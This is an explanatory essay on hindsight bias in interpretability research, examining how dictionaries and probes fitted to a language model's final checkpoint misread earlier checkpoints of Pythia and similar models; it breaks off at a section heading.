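# Hindsight bias from interpretability dictionaries fitted to a model's final checkpoint

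## What does it mean to read a model's training with a tool fitted at the end?

A language model begins as a large set of random numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many thousands of steps so that the model better predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any step. A long series of checkpoints is the closest thing researchers have to a record of how a model learned. Researchers often use the checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) count 154 public checkpoints for each Pythia model: one from before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

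Most interpretability research examines what finished models compute internally. To study how a model got there, researchers often fit a tool to the last checkpoint and then run it on earlier ones. But the tool can detect only what was present at the end, so the resulting history of training leaves out anything the model learned and later lost, and shows only gains. Hindsight bias, as applied to these tools, is the distortion that comes from describing training only in terms of what exists at its end.

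### Activations, features and dictionaries

When a model processes a sentence, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Pythia-70M, a very small model in the Pythia family, has 512 dimensions. A feature is a direction in this space that is active on a recognisable set of inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature that is active mostly on apostrophes. Removing it from the activation lowered the model's score for the "s" that tends to follow an apostrophe more than its score for any other token.

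Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature must overlap with others. Overlapping features interfere when they are active together, which means the arrangement works well only if each feature is rarely active. This hypothesis suggests recovering the features by looking for a large set of directions such that each activation can be rebuilt from just a few of them.

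A sparse autoencoder (SAE) carries out that search. It is a small network with one hidden layer, and in Cunningham and colleagues' version it treats an activation x like this:

- Encoder: c = ReLU(Mx + b)
- Decoder: x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix M, adds an offset b and applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. The resulting code c usually has many more entries than x. Each row fᵢ of M is one learned direction, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The decoder adds these directions together, each weighted by its entry in the code, to give the reconstruction x̂. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the code, weighted by α, which pushes most entries to zero. Other designs use separate matrices for the encoder and decoder, or enforce sparsity more directly.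 For example, the SAEs in *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) keep the 32 largest entries of each code and discard the rest.

Explained variance and the number of features active on a typical input summarize the fit. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the variance of the data, so 1 means a perfect reconstruction, 0 means one no better than the data's average, and a negative value means one worse than the average. The two measures trade off against each other. For example, He and colleagues fitted SAEs to the last checkpoint of Pythia-160M's readout, the matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Widening the dictionary from 6,144 to 65,536 features raised explained variance from 0.758 to 0.963, but also raised the average number of active features from 864 to 5,967.

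A dictionary with a good score can still be an incomplete list of the model's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations of Llama 3 8B and varied only the random starting point. With about 131,000 features per dictionary, only 30% of the features appeared across the different starts. So a final dictionary can miss features even in the final model it was fitted to, not only in earlier checkpoints.

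The other common tool is the linear probe. Unlike an SAE, which returns thousands of features that nobody specified, a probe tests for one property that the researcher picks in advance. The researcher collects activations from inputs with and without the property and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 240 sentence pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". It averaged each sentence's activations at a given layer and trained one linear classifier per layer to separate the morally loaded sentences from the neutral ones. If a classifier is highly accurate on sentences held back from training, researchers usually conclude that the layer encodes the property.

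### Running a tool backward, refitting it, or fitting it to everything

A researcher with a series of checkpoints can use these tools in at least three ways, and the bias enters differently in each.

One is to freeze the final tool and run it backward. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, define a frozen probe as one fitted once and applied unchanged, and the same definition works for a dictionary. Suppose an early checkpoint had a feature g that later training erased. The final dictionary has no entry for g. Write the early activation as

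x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + r,

where the directions f all come from the last checkpoint and r is whatever the reconstruction misses. The contribution of g then has two places to go. Some of it lands in r, where it lowers explained variance and leaves no other trace. The rest lands in the coefficients of final features that happen to point partly the same way, and there it looks like faint early activity of features that the model may not yet have had. Neither outcome puts g on the timeline. (The second also makes the early model look like a weak copy of the late one, which is a matter of geometry.)

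A frozen tool can also mismeasure things that did survive. If the early model held the same information along a different direction, a tool fixed to the final direction will show it as weak or absent. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured this kind of mismatch forward in time, using a probe fitted to the starting model on later checkpoints. Their prompts pair names with tasks, add distracting text and then ask which task belongs to one of the names, and the probe reads the right answer from the model's hidden state. During reinforcement learning on coding problems, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes trained anew at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. So roughly half of the frozen probe's apparent loss came from using an old probe on a changed model. They caution that this does not show how much of the change was rotated directions and how much was lost information.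 The training was also short and started from an already capable model, so I would not assume the effect is the same size for a tool carried back to step 1,000 of pretraining.

Refitting the probe at each checkpoint deals with the mismatch, because the probe can then find its property along whatever direction that checkpoint uses, even very early in training. He et al. trained a fresh probe at each of 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B to read whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. By step 512 the probe was close to perfect, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance, so dating the skill from the model's output would have put it too late.

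Refitting does not remove bias in the choice of which concepts to track. If a researcher tracks subject number because finished models handle it, the curve may be entirely accurate and the history still lopsided, since nobody trains a probe for a distinction that the model drew at step 500 and had dropped by step 5,000. This bias can be quite mild. Reblitz-Richardson used the finished OLMo-2 1B model to validate a harder set of sentences, in which moral meaning depends on a combination of words, before probing earlier checkpoints with them. That is a sensible precaution against a useless dataset, but it also gives the final model a small influence over what is tracked.

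Probe accuracy can also level off over long runs while the model is still changing, a weakness that is unrelated to hindsight but can look like it. On the 37 early checkpoints that Reblitz-Richardson studied, accuracy on the simpler sentence pairs averaged about 95% by step 4,000 and hardly moved for the remaining 33,000 or so steps. The probe had hit its ceiling, but his other measure, the amount of noise needed to make the probe fail, showed that the model was still changing in at least some respects.

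The remaining practice is to fit one tool to many checkpoints together, usually a crosscoder, which has a single list of features and a separate set of directions for each checkpoint. Early checkpoints then help determine what the features are. He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to 32 checkpoints of the readout. For comparison, they also applied an SAE fitted to the final checkpoint to earlier ones, and it reconstructed the last checkpoint well but failed on early ones.

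When the final tool is frozen, the bias is that researchers can describe an early checkpoint only with the final model's features and directions. When the tool is refitted to each checkpoint, the directions can change, and only the list of concepts comes from the final model. In psychology, hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Here the bias comes from the tool or the list of concepts, so it would remain even if the researcher's judgement were fair.

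### Saphra's case against studying only the finished model

The best-known argument for studying a model's training is Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Her "creationists" are researchers who explain a trained network without asking how it developed. She opens with the example of a bird feeding a cuckoo chick, which Europeans for centuries thought was a gracious host. Only the evolutionary history shows that the bird is being tricked.

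She borrows several possibilities from biology that a static analysis has trouble ruling out. A structure that had a function early in training may now be vestigial, like the human tailbone. One feature may depend on another that came before it, as a complex eye depends on earlier light sensing. Features may compete, so a model that relies on one never develops the other very far. And some structures may be side effects that never had a function. Any of these can look like a working part from the outside. She also doesn't think that editing the finished model settles the matter, because an intervention can create conditions in the network that never occurred in training, and its odd behaviour there may be an artefact.

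She writes that the presence of a feature at the end of training is, on its own, "hardly informative" about inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The network may have had a bias towards the feature all along, or the data may have forced it to learn the feature late. She cites Lovering and co-authors, who found that a fine-tuned model's performance is more closely related to how easily a feature can be extracted at the start of training, taken together with the fine-tuning data, than to the results of probing at the end.

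A case from her research shows what checkpoints can add. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the results fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently. They suspected that each cluster was a basin in which training runs got stuck. But one cluster might have been merely an earlier stage of the other, which would have meant that some runs were just slower. Checkpoints largely settled the question in favour of basins. Models near the centre of a cluster became more tightly bound to it as training went on, though some others crossed over to the better cluster.

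She therefore proposes that researchers who have analyzed a final model also "apply that analysis to several intermediate checkpoints," which she says involves very little overhead.

For the clusters that is right, since researchers compute how two models connect on the loss surface afresh for each pair. With an SAE, part of the analysis is itself trained, so "apply that analysis" can mean either training a new SAE at every checkpoint or running the existing one over old activations. The second takes much less compute, so it better fits the claim of little overhead, but it brings back a good part of the problem that Saphra set out to solve. A final dictionary may well show when a vestigial feature appeared, because a vestige is by definition still there at the end. It has no entry for an early feature that disappeared after a later one had depended on it, or for one that lost a competition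 outright. A researcher who runs the final dictionary over thirty checkpoints therefore still misses these parts of the history, just as a study of the final model does.

Saphra accepts that some claims about a model need no training history. A static model is enough to show that a certain neuron activates in the presence of a certain property, or that some information remains accessible. She jokes that even ancient humans could tell that eyes see, hearts pump blood "and brains are refrigerators", which partly undercuts her concession because the last claim is false. She also grants that observing training is not enough to establish causes and that doing so requires experiments.

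### From "how" to "why"

In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra distinguished between studying how a model works and studying why it works that way. Her standard example is the selective neuron in image classifiers, which is strongly active for only one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though they look like just what the network needs. She also argued that timing is useful evidence, because a structure responsible for an ability should arise together with it. In one type of language model, she and her colleagues saw an internal structure form just before a rapid improvement in grammar. Such evidence depends on accurate dates, and a tool fitted to the final model and then frozen can get the date of the structure wrong.

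The fullest version of the position is a paper Saphra wrote with Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and others for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe models as snapshots of processes that unfold over time. They want a science that can predict a model's properties from its training set-up, intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce desired properties. They return to the selective neurons, which later work by Ranadive and co-authors traced to a remnant of early training. They also point out that SAEs yield plausible-looking features even on networks with random, untrained weights. A tidy feature from a dictionary refitted at an early checkpoint may therefore reflect the structure of the text rather than anything the model has learned. They argue for describing models at a level above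 the single neuron, because the neurons that take part in a mechanism fluctuate over training even where the mechanism is stable.

The early model is likely to be more than a weaker version of the late one. In *How a model got its weights*, a sympathetic commentary on the Biderman paper, Trott describes a study of small language models whose predictions most resembled simple word frequencies at around step 1,000. Their resemblance to the statistics of word pairs peaked later, followed by triples and longer runs. The models then moved on to predictions that none of these statistics capture.

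A dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint can't be used to predict or intervene in a training run, because it doesn't exist until the run ends. Researchers can instead fit a tool earlier, freeze it and use it on later checkpoints, and this works better than the staleness result above might suggest. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports on probes that forecast a model's benchmark performance. One trained at step 200,000 of an OLMo-3 run still scored about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and one trained at step 400,000 of the model Apertus-8B scored 0.74 at step 2,627,000. A different probe design in the same study dropped from 0.67 to 0.56, so how well a tool lasts depends on its design. Both of the probes that lasted were also trained hundreds of thousands of steps into the run, long after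 the first few thousand steps, in which He and colleagues found Pythia's readout changing most.

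## Why does a final yardstick make learning look like a steady approach?

Researchers describe how a model changed by comparing each checkpoint with a reference, which often comes from the end of training. It may be a final dictionary, the final direction of a single feature, or a set of texts that strongly activate a feature in the finished model. Such a yardstick tends to give a curve that rises over training and peaks at the last checkpoint, even if the model isn't progressing toward any particular state. This happens partly because of which features the yardstick includes, partly because of what happens to those it leaves out, and partly because features change direction during training.

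### Only survivors get an entry

Suppose a historian reconstructs a company's past by interviewing its current staff. All of the interviewees work there now, but some had not yet joined in earlier years. The number of interviewees who worked there in a given year is therefore highest today, even if the company has been shrinking for a decade.

A final dictionary has the same problem. Let S(t) be the set of features present at checkpoint t, and let T be the last checkpoint. Even a perfect final dictionary lists only S(T), so its record of checkpoint t covers only the features in both S(t) and S(T). That overlap is never larger than S(T), and it equals S(T) when t = T. The number of listed features that are present therefore ends at its maximum, whatever the model did earlier in training. A listed feature can disappear and come back, but it is always present at T.

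Constant turnover is enough to produce a growth curve. If a model always has 1,000 features and replaces a random 10% of them between one checkpoint and the next, it never accumulates features. But 90% of the features in the final dictionary are present one checkpoint before the end, about 35% ten checkpoints before and about 12% twenty checkpoints before. On a plot, the model appears to acquire its features steadily.

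The choice of examples can also introduce selection, even when the dictionary isn't frozen. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE at each of a series of Pythia-410M checkpoints, starting each SAE from the previous one to follow a numbered feature through training. To measure how a feature forms, they took the 25 tokens in context that activate it most at the last checkpoint. At each earlier checkpoint, they then computed how similar these tokens' activations were to one another, minus the same figure for random tokens. For most features this difference rose smoothly over training, and they concluded that formation is mostly gradual. But a set chosen this way excludes tokens that clustered together early in training and drifted apart later.

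One of their features, for example, was active at initialization on both senses of "firm", as in "absolutely firm" and "oil firm". Partway through training, its top examples still included both a firm mattress and a brokerage firm. At the last checkpoint, the examples they list are all companies. Xu and colleagues could see this narrowing because here they listed the top examples separately for each stage. If the 25 tokens all come from the last checkpoint, they are likely to be companies too, and the curve can't show that the mattress sense dropped out.

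Their definition of a "formed" feature also depends on the end of training. A feature whose meaning changes counts as formed from the checkpoint where it takes on the meaning it keeps until training ends. So a feature with a clear meaning for half of training and none afterwards never counts as formed.

The measure doesn't make every curve rise, though. Features that respond to one token, such as "century", typically scored high from the start, while features for broader concepts started lower and climbed. Since both groups went through the same selection, I find the difference between them more believable than the general upward trend.

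### What the listed directions cannot express

A final dictionary has to rebuild an early activation x out of final directions. In the simplest case those directions are at right angles to one another and the tool may use all of them. The reconstruction is then Px, the projection of x onto the space that the directions span, and

share explained = ‖Px‖² / ‖x‖².

A component at right angles to that space increases the fraction's denominator but not its numerator. This makes the fit worse, which most people expect early in training anyway.

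Real dictionaries have more directions than dimensions, so some combination of final directions can normally reach any point, including one along an abandoned direction. But the encoder learned which directions to combine from final activations, with a penalty for using many of them, and nothing in its training rewarded the unusual combination that an abandoned feature would need. Most of such a feature will therefore probably end up in the reconstruction error rather than in the coefficients of final features.

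Researchers can inspect a dictionary feature by reading its top examples. The error is a leftover vector for each token, with no parts to inspect, so studies usually report it as a single number. That number can look good even when the error changes the model's predictions. For example, the crosscoder that He and colleagues fitted to Pythia-1B's readout explains 86% of the variance. But when they replaced the last checkpoint's readout with its reconstruction, the top predicted token stayed the same in only 70% of cases, even though they had included that checkpoint when fitting the crosscoder.

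### Features that turn

A feature can stay at strength 1 throughout training while its direction changes. If its current direction makes an angle θ with its final one, a tool fixed to the final direction measures its strength as cos θ and explains cos² θ of its squared length. The measured strength is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.17 at 80 degrees and 0.71 at 45 degrees. As the feature turns toward its final direction, it therefore appears to be absent at first and then to grow gradually, even though its strength never changed.

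An SAE can make the same rotation look like a sudden arrival because of the offset in its encoder. With an offset of −0.5, the reading is zero until the angle falls below 60 degrees, then starts to climb. When the feature appears to form therefore depends on the offset and on how fast the feature turned.

One reason a feature's direction can change during training is that the loss often doesn't fix it. A two-layer linear network outputs W₂W₁x, and for any invertible matrix R, the weights W₂R⁻¹ and RW₁ give the same output with a different hidden layer. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) simulates random walks among such equivalent networks. Each step adds noise to both weight matrices, then uses gradient descent to return to a solution of the task. A tool fitted to the hidden layer at the end of such a walk would show a long approach to the final directions, even though the network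 returned to full performance at every step. Language models have some of this freedom too. He and colleagues point out that rescaling each coordinate of the last hidden state and undoing the rescaling in the readout doesn't change any output.

In the models that Xu and colleagues studied, most feature directions moved a great deal, often even after the feature's meaning had settled.

A change of direction can also make an early checkpoint look better than it was. He and colleagues tested Pythia-1B at step 1,000 on choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Its accuracy was 0.800 with its own readout and 0.925 with the final readout applied to the same hidden states. They then rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible. If the gain had come only from a better internal arrangement of the final readout, it should have survived the rotation, but accuracy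 fell to 0.566. The gain therefore depended on how the final readout happened to be oriented relative to the early states, so 0.925 does not measure what the model could do at step 1,000.

### A worked example

Put one turning feature and one transient together. The surviving feature has strength 1 at all five checkpoints and turns toward its final direction. The transient is always at right angles to it and to its final direction, and its strength s goes from 0 up to 2 and back down to 0. A dictionary that holds only the survivor's final direction explains

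cos² θ / (1 + s²)

of the squared length.

| Checkpoint | Survivor's angle to its final direction | Transient's strength | Total squared length | Squared length along the final direction | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 80° | 2 | 5.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 45° | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 15° | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0° | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

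The surviving feature never changed in strength, and at checkpoint 2, four fifths of the squared length belonged to a feature that has no entry in the dictionary. But anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that the model learned one thing, slowly at first, and had nearly finished by checkpoint 4.

The example depends on when the transient appears. It peaks when the final direction explains almost nothing, so it can barely reduce the fit. If it instead appeared only at checkpoint 4, again with strength 2, the shares would be 0, 0.03, 0.50, 0.19 and 1.00. A large, late transient therefore leaves an unexplained dip in the fit, which is worth investigating. A crosscoder study by He and colleagues found such a dip at step 116,000 of Pythia-1B. A check that interpolated the raw weights showed an irregularity at the same point, so the crosscoder was not the only cause.

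### Undirected motion also looks like approach

Even if a researcher could track every feature with no reconstruction error, rising similarity to the final state would be weak evidence that the model was heading toward it, because a random walk also tends to become more similar to its endpoint over time.

Let x_t be the position after t steps, measured from the starting point. Each step is an independent random vector with mean zero and expected squared length σ², spread over many dimensions. The cosine between x_t and the endpoint x_T then follows in three lines:

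- Independent steps are nearly at right angles in many dimensions, so their squared lengths add up: ‖x_t‖² ≈ tσ² and ‖x_T‖² ≈ Tσ².
- The endpoint is x_t plus all the later steps, which are nearly at right angles to x_t, so x_t · x_T ≈ ‖x_t‖² ≈ tσ².
- Dividing by the two lengths gives cos(x_t, x_T) ≈ tσ² / √(tσ² · Tσ²) = √(t/T).

The cosine with the endpoint is about 0.32 at 10% of the run, 0.50 at 25% and 0.71 at 50%. It rises even though no step is directed toward the endpoint, because the endpoint is the sum of all the steps, including those already taken. A tool that holds only the final direction explains a share equal to the squared cosine, t/T, which rises linearly from 0 to 1.

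Singh, He and colleagues (2024) derive a more general version, in which the step size can vary, in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*. In their formula, the sum of squared learning rates up to each point replaces t and T. The overall size of the learning rate cancels, but its schedule can have a large effect. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 30 and 60. A random walk on that schedule has a cosine of 0.54 with its endpoint after 9 epochs and 0.995 after 30. The cosine rises quickly and then levels off, which could easily be mistaken for learning followed by convergence.

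The derivation makes several assumptions:

- **Many dimensions.** In d dimensions, chance overlaps between unrelated directions are about 1/√d in size. That is 0.04 for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, but larger if the steps keep to a few directions.
- **A starting point at zero.** If a researcher compares raw weights rather than changes since initialization, the shared starting weights raise every cosine.
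- **Independent steps with mean zero.** Momentum, a common training method that carries part of each update over into the next, breaks independence. A constant push in one direction breaks the mean-zero assumption and changes the curve much more.

A model's cosine with its final position can keep rising even after the model has finished learning. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, study a walk in a bowl-shaped loss, where each step adds noise and also pulls the position a fraction α of the way back to the minimum. A walk that starts at the minimum first moves outward like an ordinary random walk. After roughly 1/(2α) steps (for small α), the pull balances the noise, and the walk keeps wandering at a fixed distance from the minimum. If the bowl curves equally in all directions, the loss is now constant.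 But the cosine between the position at step t and the last position, at step T, is about (1 − α)^(T − t), which rises until the end. For α = 0.001, it is 0.05 at 3,000 steps before the end, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.90 at 100. This is the same curve as in the turnover example, where a fixed share of the features disappeared at each checkpoint.

### Does real training behave like a random walk?

The final yardstick only partly explains why learning looks like a steady approach. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied principal component analysis (PCA), a common way to plot training runs, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They proved that for a long random walk in very many dimensions, the k-th component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first accounts for about 61%. Movement along the first component follows half a cosine wave, from one extreme to the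 other without turning back. A random walk therefore looks like steady progress, even though PCA uses all the checkpoints and doesn't single out the last one.

They then trained a version of ResNet-50 for 150,000 steps. The variances of the components after the first generally matched those of a random walk. The first component accounted for a larger share of the variance than it would in a random walk, especially late in training, and they describe the result as a random walk with a large drift.

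Singh and colleagues later also found that ResNet-50's path through training was much more consistent in direction than a random walk whose step size shrank in a similar way. When they turned off both momentum and weight decay (a constant pull of the weights toward zero), the average cosine between checkpoints rose from 0.764 to 0.979. Accuracy fell from about 76% to 68.7%, however, so a straighter path is not a sign of better learning.

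*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) tests each weight for drift by comparing the total distance it travelled with its final distance from its starting point. The two were proportional, but this is weak evidence of drift, because in a random walk the weights with larger steps also tend to travel further and end further away. The stronger evidence is that no weights travelled a long way and ended close to their starting point, whereas in a pure random walk about 8% of weights would end within a tenth of the typical displacement for their step size.

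So the null does not describe real networks, but it is still the right baseline for a curve. Adding a constant drift to the walk shows what to look for. Let k be the squared distance due to drift divided by the squared distance due to noise at the end of the run. With τ = t/T, the cosine becomes √(τ(1 + k)/(1 + kτ)).

| Type of path | 10% of run | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, equal steps | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
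| Random walk, ResNet-50's learning-rate schedule | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal steps with strong drift (k = 9) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Straight line to the endpoint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model that headed straight for its final state would have a high cosine almost from the beginning. A gradual rise looks more like undirected motion. Evidence for a steady approach must come from how far the cosine lies above that of a random walk with the same learning-rate schedule.

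Xu and colleagues measured the cosine between each feature's direction and its final direction, and saw it start low, rise quickly and then level off, which they call a gradual alignment in three phases. As a control, they fine-tuned the final SAE backward through the checkpoints and got much the same curves. This is good evidence that the order in which they trained the SAEs did not create the pattern. The control can't rule out undirected drift, because both versions measure similarity to the last checkpoint, and a drifting model would also pass. The random-walk formula describes weights, and activations depend on weights in complicated ways, so it doesn't give an exact prediction for SAE features. It applies more directly to the readout, which is a matrix of weights.

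One easy check is to treat an earlier checkpoint as the end of training. With the halfway checkpoint as the endpoint, a random walk's similarity to it rises along the same square-root curve, then falls to 0.71 by the real end. If a model's curves peak just as sharply at whichever checkpoint the researcher chooses, the peak at the last one is little evidence of where training was going.

Another approach is to look for structure that the null can't produce. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) does this with a model trained on nuclear physics data. It cites Shinn (2023) on "phantom oscillations", waves that appear in PCA when the underlying data contain none, and argues that the model's own components are too specific to be phantoms. One component, for example, separates nuclei with an even number of protons from those with an odd number.

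### Running an early dictionary forward

The same effects occur in reverse with a dictionary fitted to an early checkpoint. It has no entry for anything the model learned later, so the number of its features present in the model peaks at that checkpoint. In the turnover example, only 35% of those features remain ten checkpoints later. For the random walk, the cosine between the position at 10% of the run and a later position falls from 1 to 0.63 at 25%, 0.45 at 50% and 0.32 at the end.

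In the worked example, a dictionary fitted at checkpoint 2 has two directions, one for the transient and one for the survivor as it pointed then. It explains 1.00, 0.84, 0.21 and 0.03 of the squared length at checkpoints 2 through 5, while the final dictionary explains 0.01, 0.25, 0.90 and 1.00. Training therefore looks like a steady departure when measured with the early dictionary and a steady approach when measured with the final one. Few people would take the falling curve as proof that training destroys what a model has learned, and the rising curve deserves the same caution.

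Running both dictionaries recovers the transient's whole history, because the early one correctly gives its strengths as 0, 2, 1, 0.2 and 0. But the early dictionary also shows the survivor fading from 1.00 at checkpoint 2 to 0.17 at checkpoint 5, while the final dictionary shows it growing from 0.17 to 1.00. A researcher who compared only the directions would probably report that one feature disappeared and another replaced it. To see that the two directions represent the same feature, the researcher would need to check whether they are active on the same inputs.

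Real readouts also work best on hidden states from around the same point in training. On ordinary text, He and colleagues found that the step-1,000 readout predicted the next token from Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states 1.50 nats (a unit of prediction loss) better than the step-256 readout did. Later in training, though, each checkpoint's hidden states worked best with their own readout or a neighbouring one. We would expect this if the hidden states and the readout keep changing together, whether or not they are heading toward a particular end.

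### What a frozen tool can still show

A curve from a final dictionary can fall as well as rise. If a surviving feature keeps its direction and its strength goes 0, 1, 0.3, 0.8, 1, the final dictionary will show that sequence, apart from any leakage from other features. Selection only excludes features that disappear and don't return by the final checkpoint. A smooth rise against a final yardstick is therefore compatible with very different histories, but this doesn't mean that transients are common or that real learning isn't gradual.

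A dip or bump in a survivor's record still needs checking, because leakage from a transient can create one. Suppose the transient in the worked example is at 60 degrees to the survivor's final direction instead of at right angles. It then adds half its strength to the survivor's reading, which becomes 0, 1.17, 1.21, 1.07 and 1.00. Of the 1.17 at checkpoint 2, 1.00 comes from the transient, which later disappears. The final dictionary therefore makes the surviving feature appear to arrive early and all at once, at checkpoint 2, and stay nearly constant from then on, rather than develop gradually.

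## How far do final tools misread early checkpoints?

He and colleagues ran their final SAE backward on the readout of Pythia-160M, a matrix with one row of 768 numbers for each of 50,304 tokens. As mentioned earlier, it fitted the last checkpoint well but failed on early ones. For comparison, they trained a separate SAE at each of 32 checkpoints, and a crosscoder on all 32 together. Every dictionary in this table has 8,192 features:

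| Dictionary | Explained variance | Active features per row | Weight on sparsity penalty | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE fitted to the last checkpoint | 0.793 at that checkpoint | 1,088 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Separate SAE at each checkpoint | 0.729 to 0.824 | 925 to 1,150 | 0.3 | 100 |
| Crosscoder on all 32 checkpoints | 0.776 overall | 204 | 0.3 | 300 |

Early rows aren't unusually hard to reconstruct. A separate SAE fitted to each checkpoint, the same size as the final SAE and with about as many active features, explains at least 0.729 of the variance every time, including at checkpoints where the final SAE fails. Differences in scale don't explain those failures either, because He and colleagues centre each checkpoint's rows and bring them to the same average size before fitting.

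The encoder, which was trained on final rows only, probably accounts for much of the failure. The final SAE activates 1,088 features on a typical row, which is more than the row has dimensions, so a shortage of directions is unlikely to be the cause. (The same number makes the separate SAEs less impressive. A dictionary that may use a thousand directions in a 768-dimensional space can rebuild rows that have very little structure.)

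He and colleagues plot the early failure as a curve and give no numbers for it, so its exact size is unclear. The training settings also differ between the dictionaries in the table. That weakens comparisons between its rows, but it can't explain why a single fixed SAE does well on late checkpoints and badly on early ones. A larger limitation is that the test concerns weights. Activations depend on every layer of the model, and a final dictionary could do better or worse on them.

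How early the failure occurs also matters. At step 0 the rows are random, so a final dictionary that can't rebuild them has missed nothing the model learned. By step 1,000 they have recognizable structure. He and colleagues trained new probes at each checkpoint to pick out 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of Pythia-160M. The categories came from WordNet, a hand-built database of English word meanings, so they did not depend on what the finished model represents. Median accuracy rose from 0.499, which is chance, to 0.874, and all 35 categories became readable between steps 128 and 1,000. When the researchers excluded words from the test set if a variant was in the training set, such as "Dog" when "dog" was there, final accuracy fell to 0.841 and one category was never readable, but the early rise stayed the same.

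The readout's geometry changes most in about the same period. In the three Pythia models that He and colleagues studied, the ten most important directions of the readout moved most just before step 256 or step 512. A score that combines six measures of change in the crosscoder's features peaks slightly later, between steps 512 and 1,600 (about 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training). One of the six measures is movement relative to a feature's final direction, so the score partly depends on the final checkpoint. But the other five don't use the end of training, and 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries checked gave the same window. In OLMo-2-7B the score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but the peak wasn't clearly larger than would be expected if the measures aligned by chance.

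The readout changes smoothly late in training. The researchers interpolated the crosscoder between neighbouring checkpoints for eight Pythia-160M checkpoints that were absent from the fit, all from step 10,000 onward, and lost at most 0.011 of explained variance. So a dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint's readout is probably least reliable for the first one or two percent of training, and much more reliable after that.

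### Leaving the first steps out of the fit

He and colleagues also tested whether a dictionary can find early features if its training data excludes the earliest checkpoints. They sorted the features of their Pythia-1B crosscoder by how their strength changed over training. A feature counts as early-decaying if it is strong early, peaks in the first 45% of the logarithmic time scale and is much weaker late. In the crosscoder fitted to checkpoints from step 0 onward, 24% of the features were early-decaying. In another crosscoder, fitted to 32 checkpoints starting at step 256 (less than 0.2% of the way through training), the share was 0.02%.

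The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because "early" is defined relative to the range of checkpoints. In the full range, the early period ends at about step 62. In the shortened range, it runs from step 256 to about step 2,350, most of which counts as the middle of training under the full range. A feature that faded between steps 60 and 256 couldn't qualify under the second definition.

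The shift explains very little here. When He and colleagues applied the same rules to the original crosscoder's record from step 256 onward, 25.4% of its features still counted as early-decaying. Measuring how often each feature is active, instead of how strong it is, gave the same contrast. In the original crosscoder, 6.5% of features peaked by step 1,000 and ended below half their peak, compared with 0.012% in the late-starting one. The model and the definitions were the same, so the difference comes from which checkpoints were used in the fit.

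This could mean that the early checkpoints contain real features that a dictionary can't learn unless it is trained on those checkpoints, which would be the plainest form of hindsight bias. Or the crosscoder may use some of its features to represent the rows' random starting values, which fade as training overwrites them. He and colleagues suggest that early-decaying features may belong to the stage when a model predicts mostly from word frequencies, but they leave the cause open. The timing somewhat supports the second explanation, because early-peaking features cluster between steps 16 and 128, before most of the word categories become readable.

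The share is also unstable. It ranged from 7% to 46% in Pythia-160M as the dictionary's width and sparsity settings changed, and from 24% to 41% in Pythia-1B. In Pythia-6.9B it was zero. Repeated fits with the same settings differed by only about one percentage point, so these differences aren't random noise. The 24% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of early training a final dictionary misses. The drop to 0.02% is better evidence, because it shows that omitting a tiny part of the run can remove a whole class of features from the record, and a final dictionary omits all of the run except its last checkpoint.

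### Reading early hidden states through the final readout

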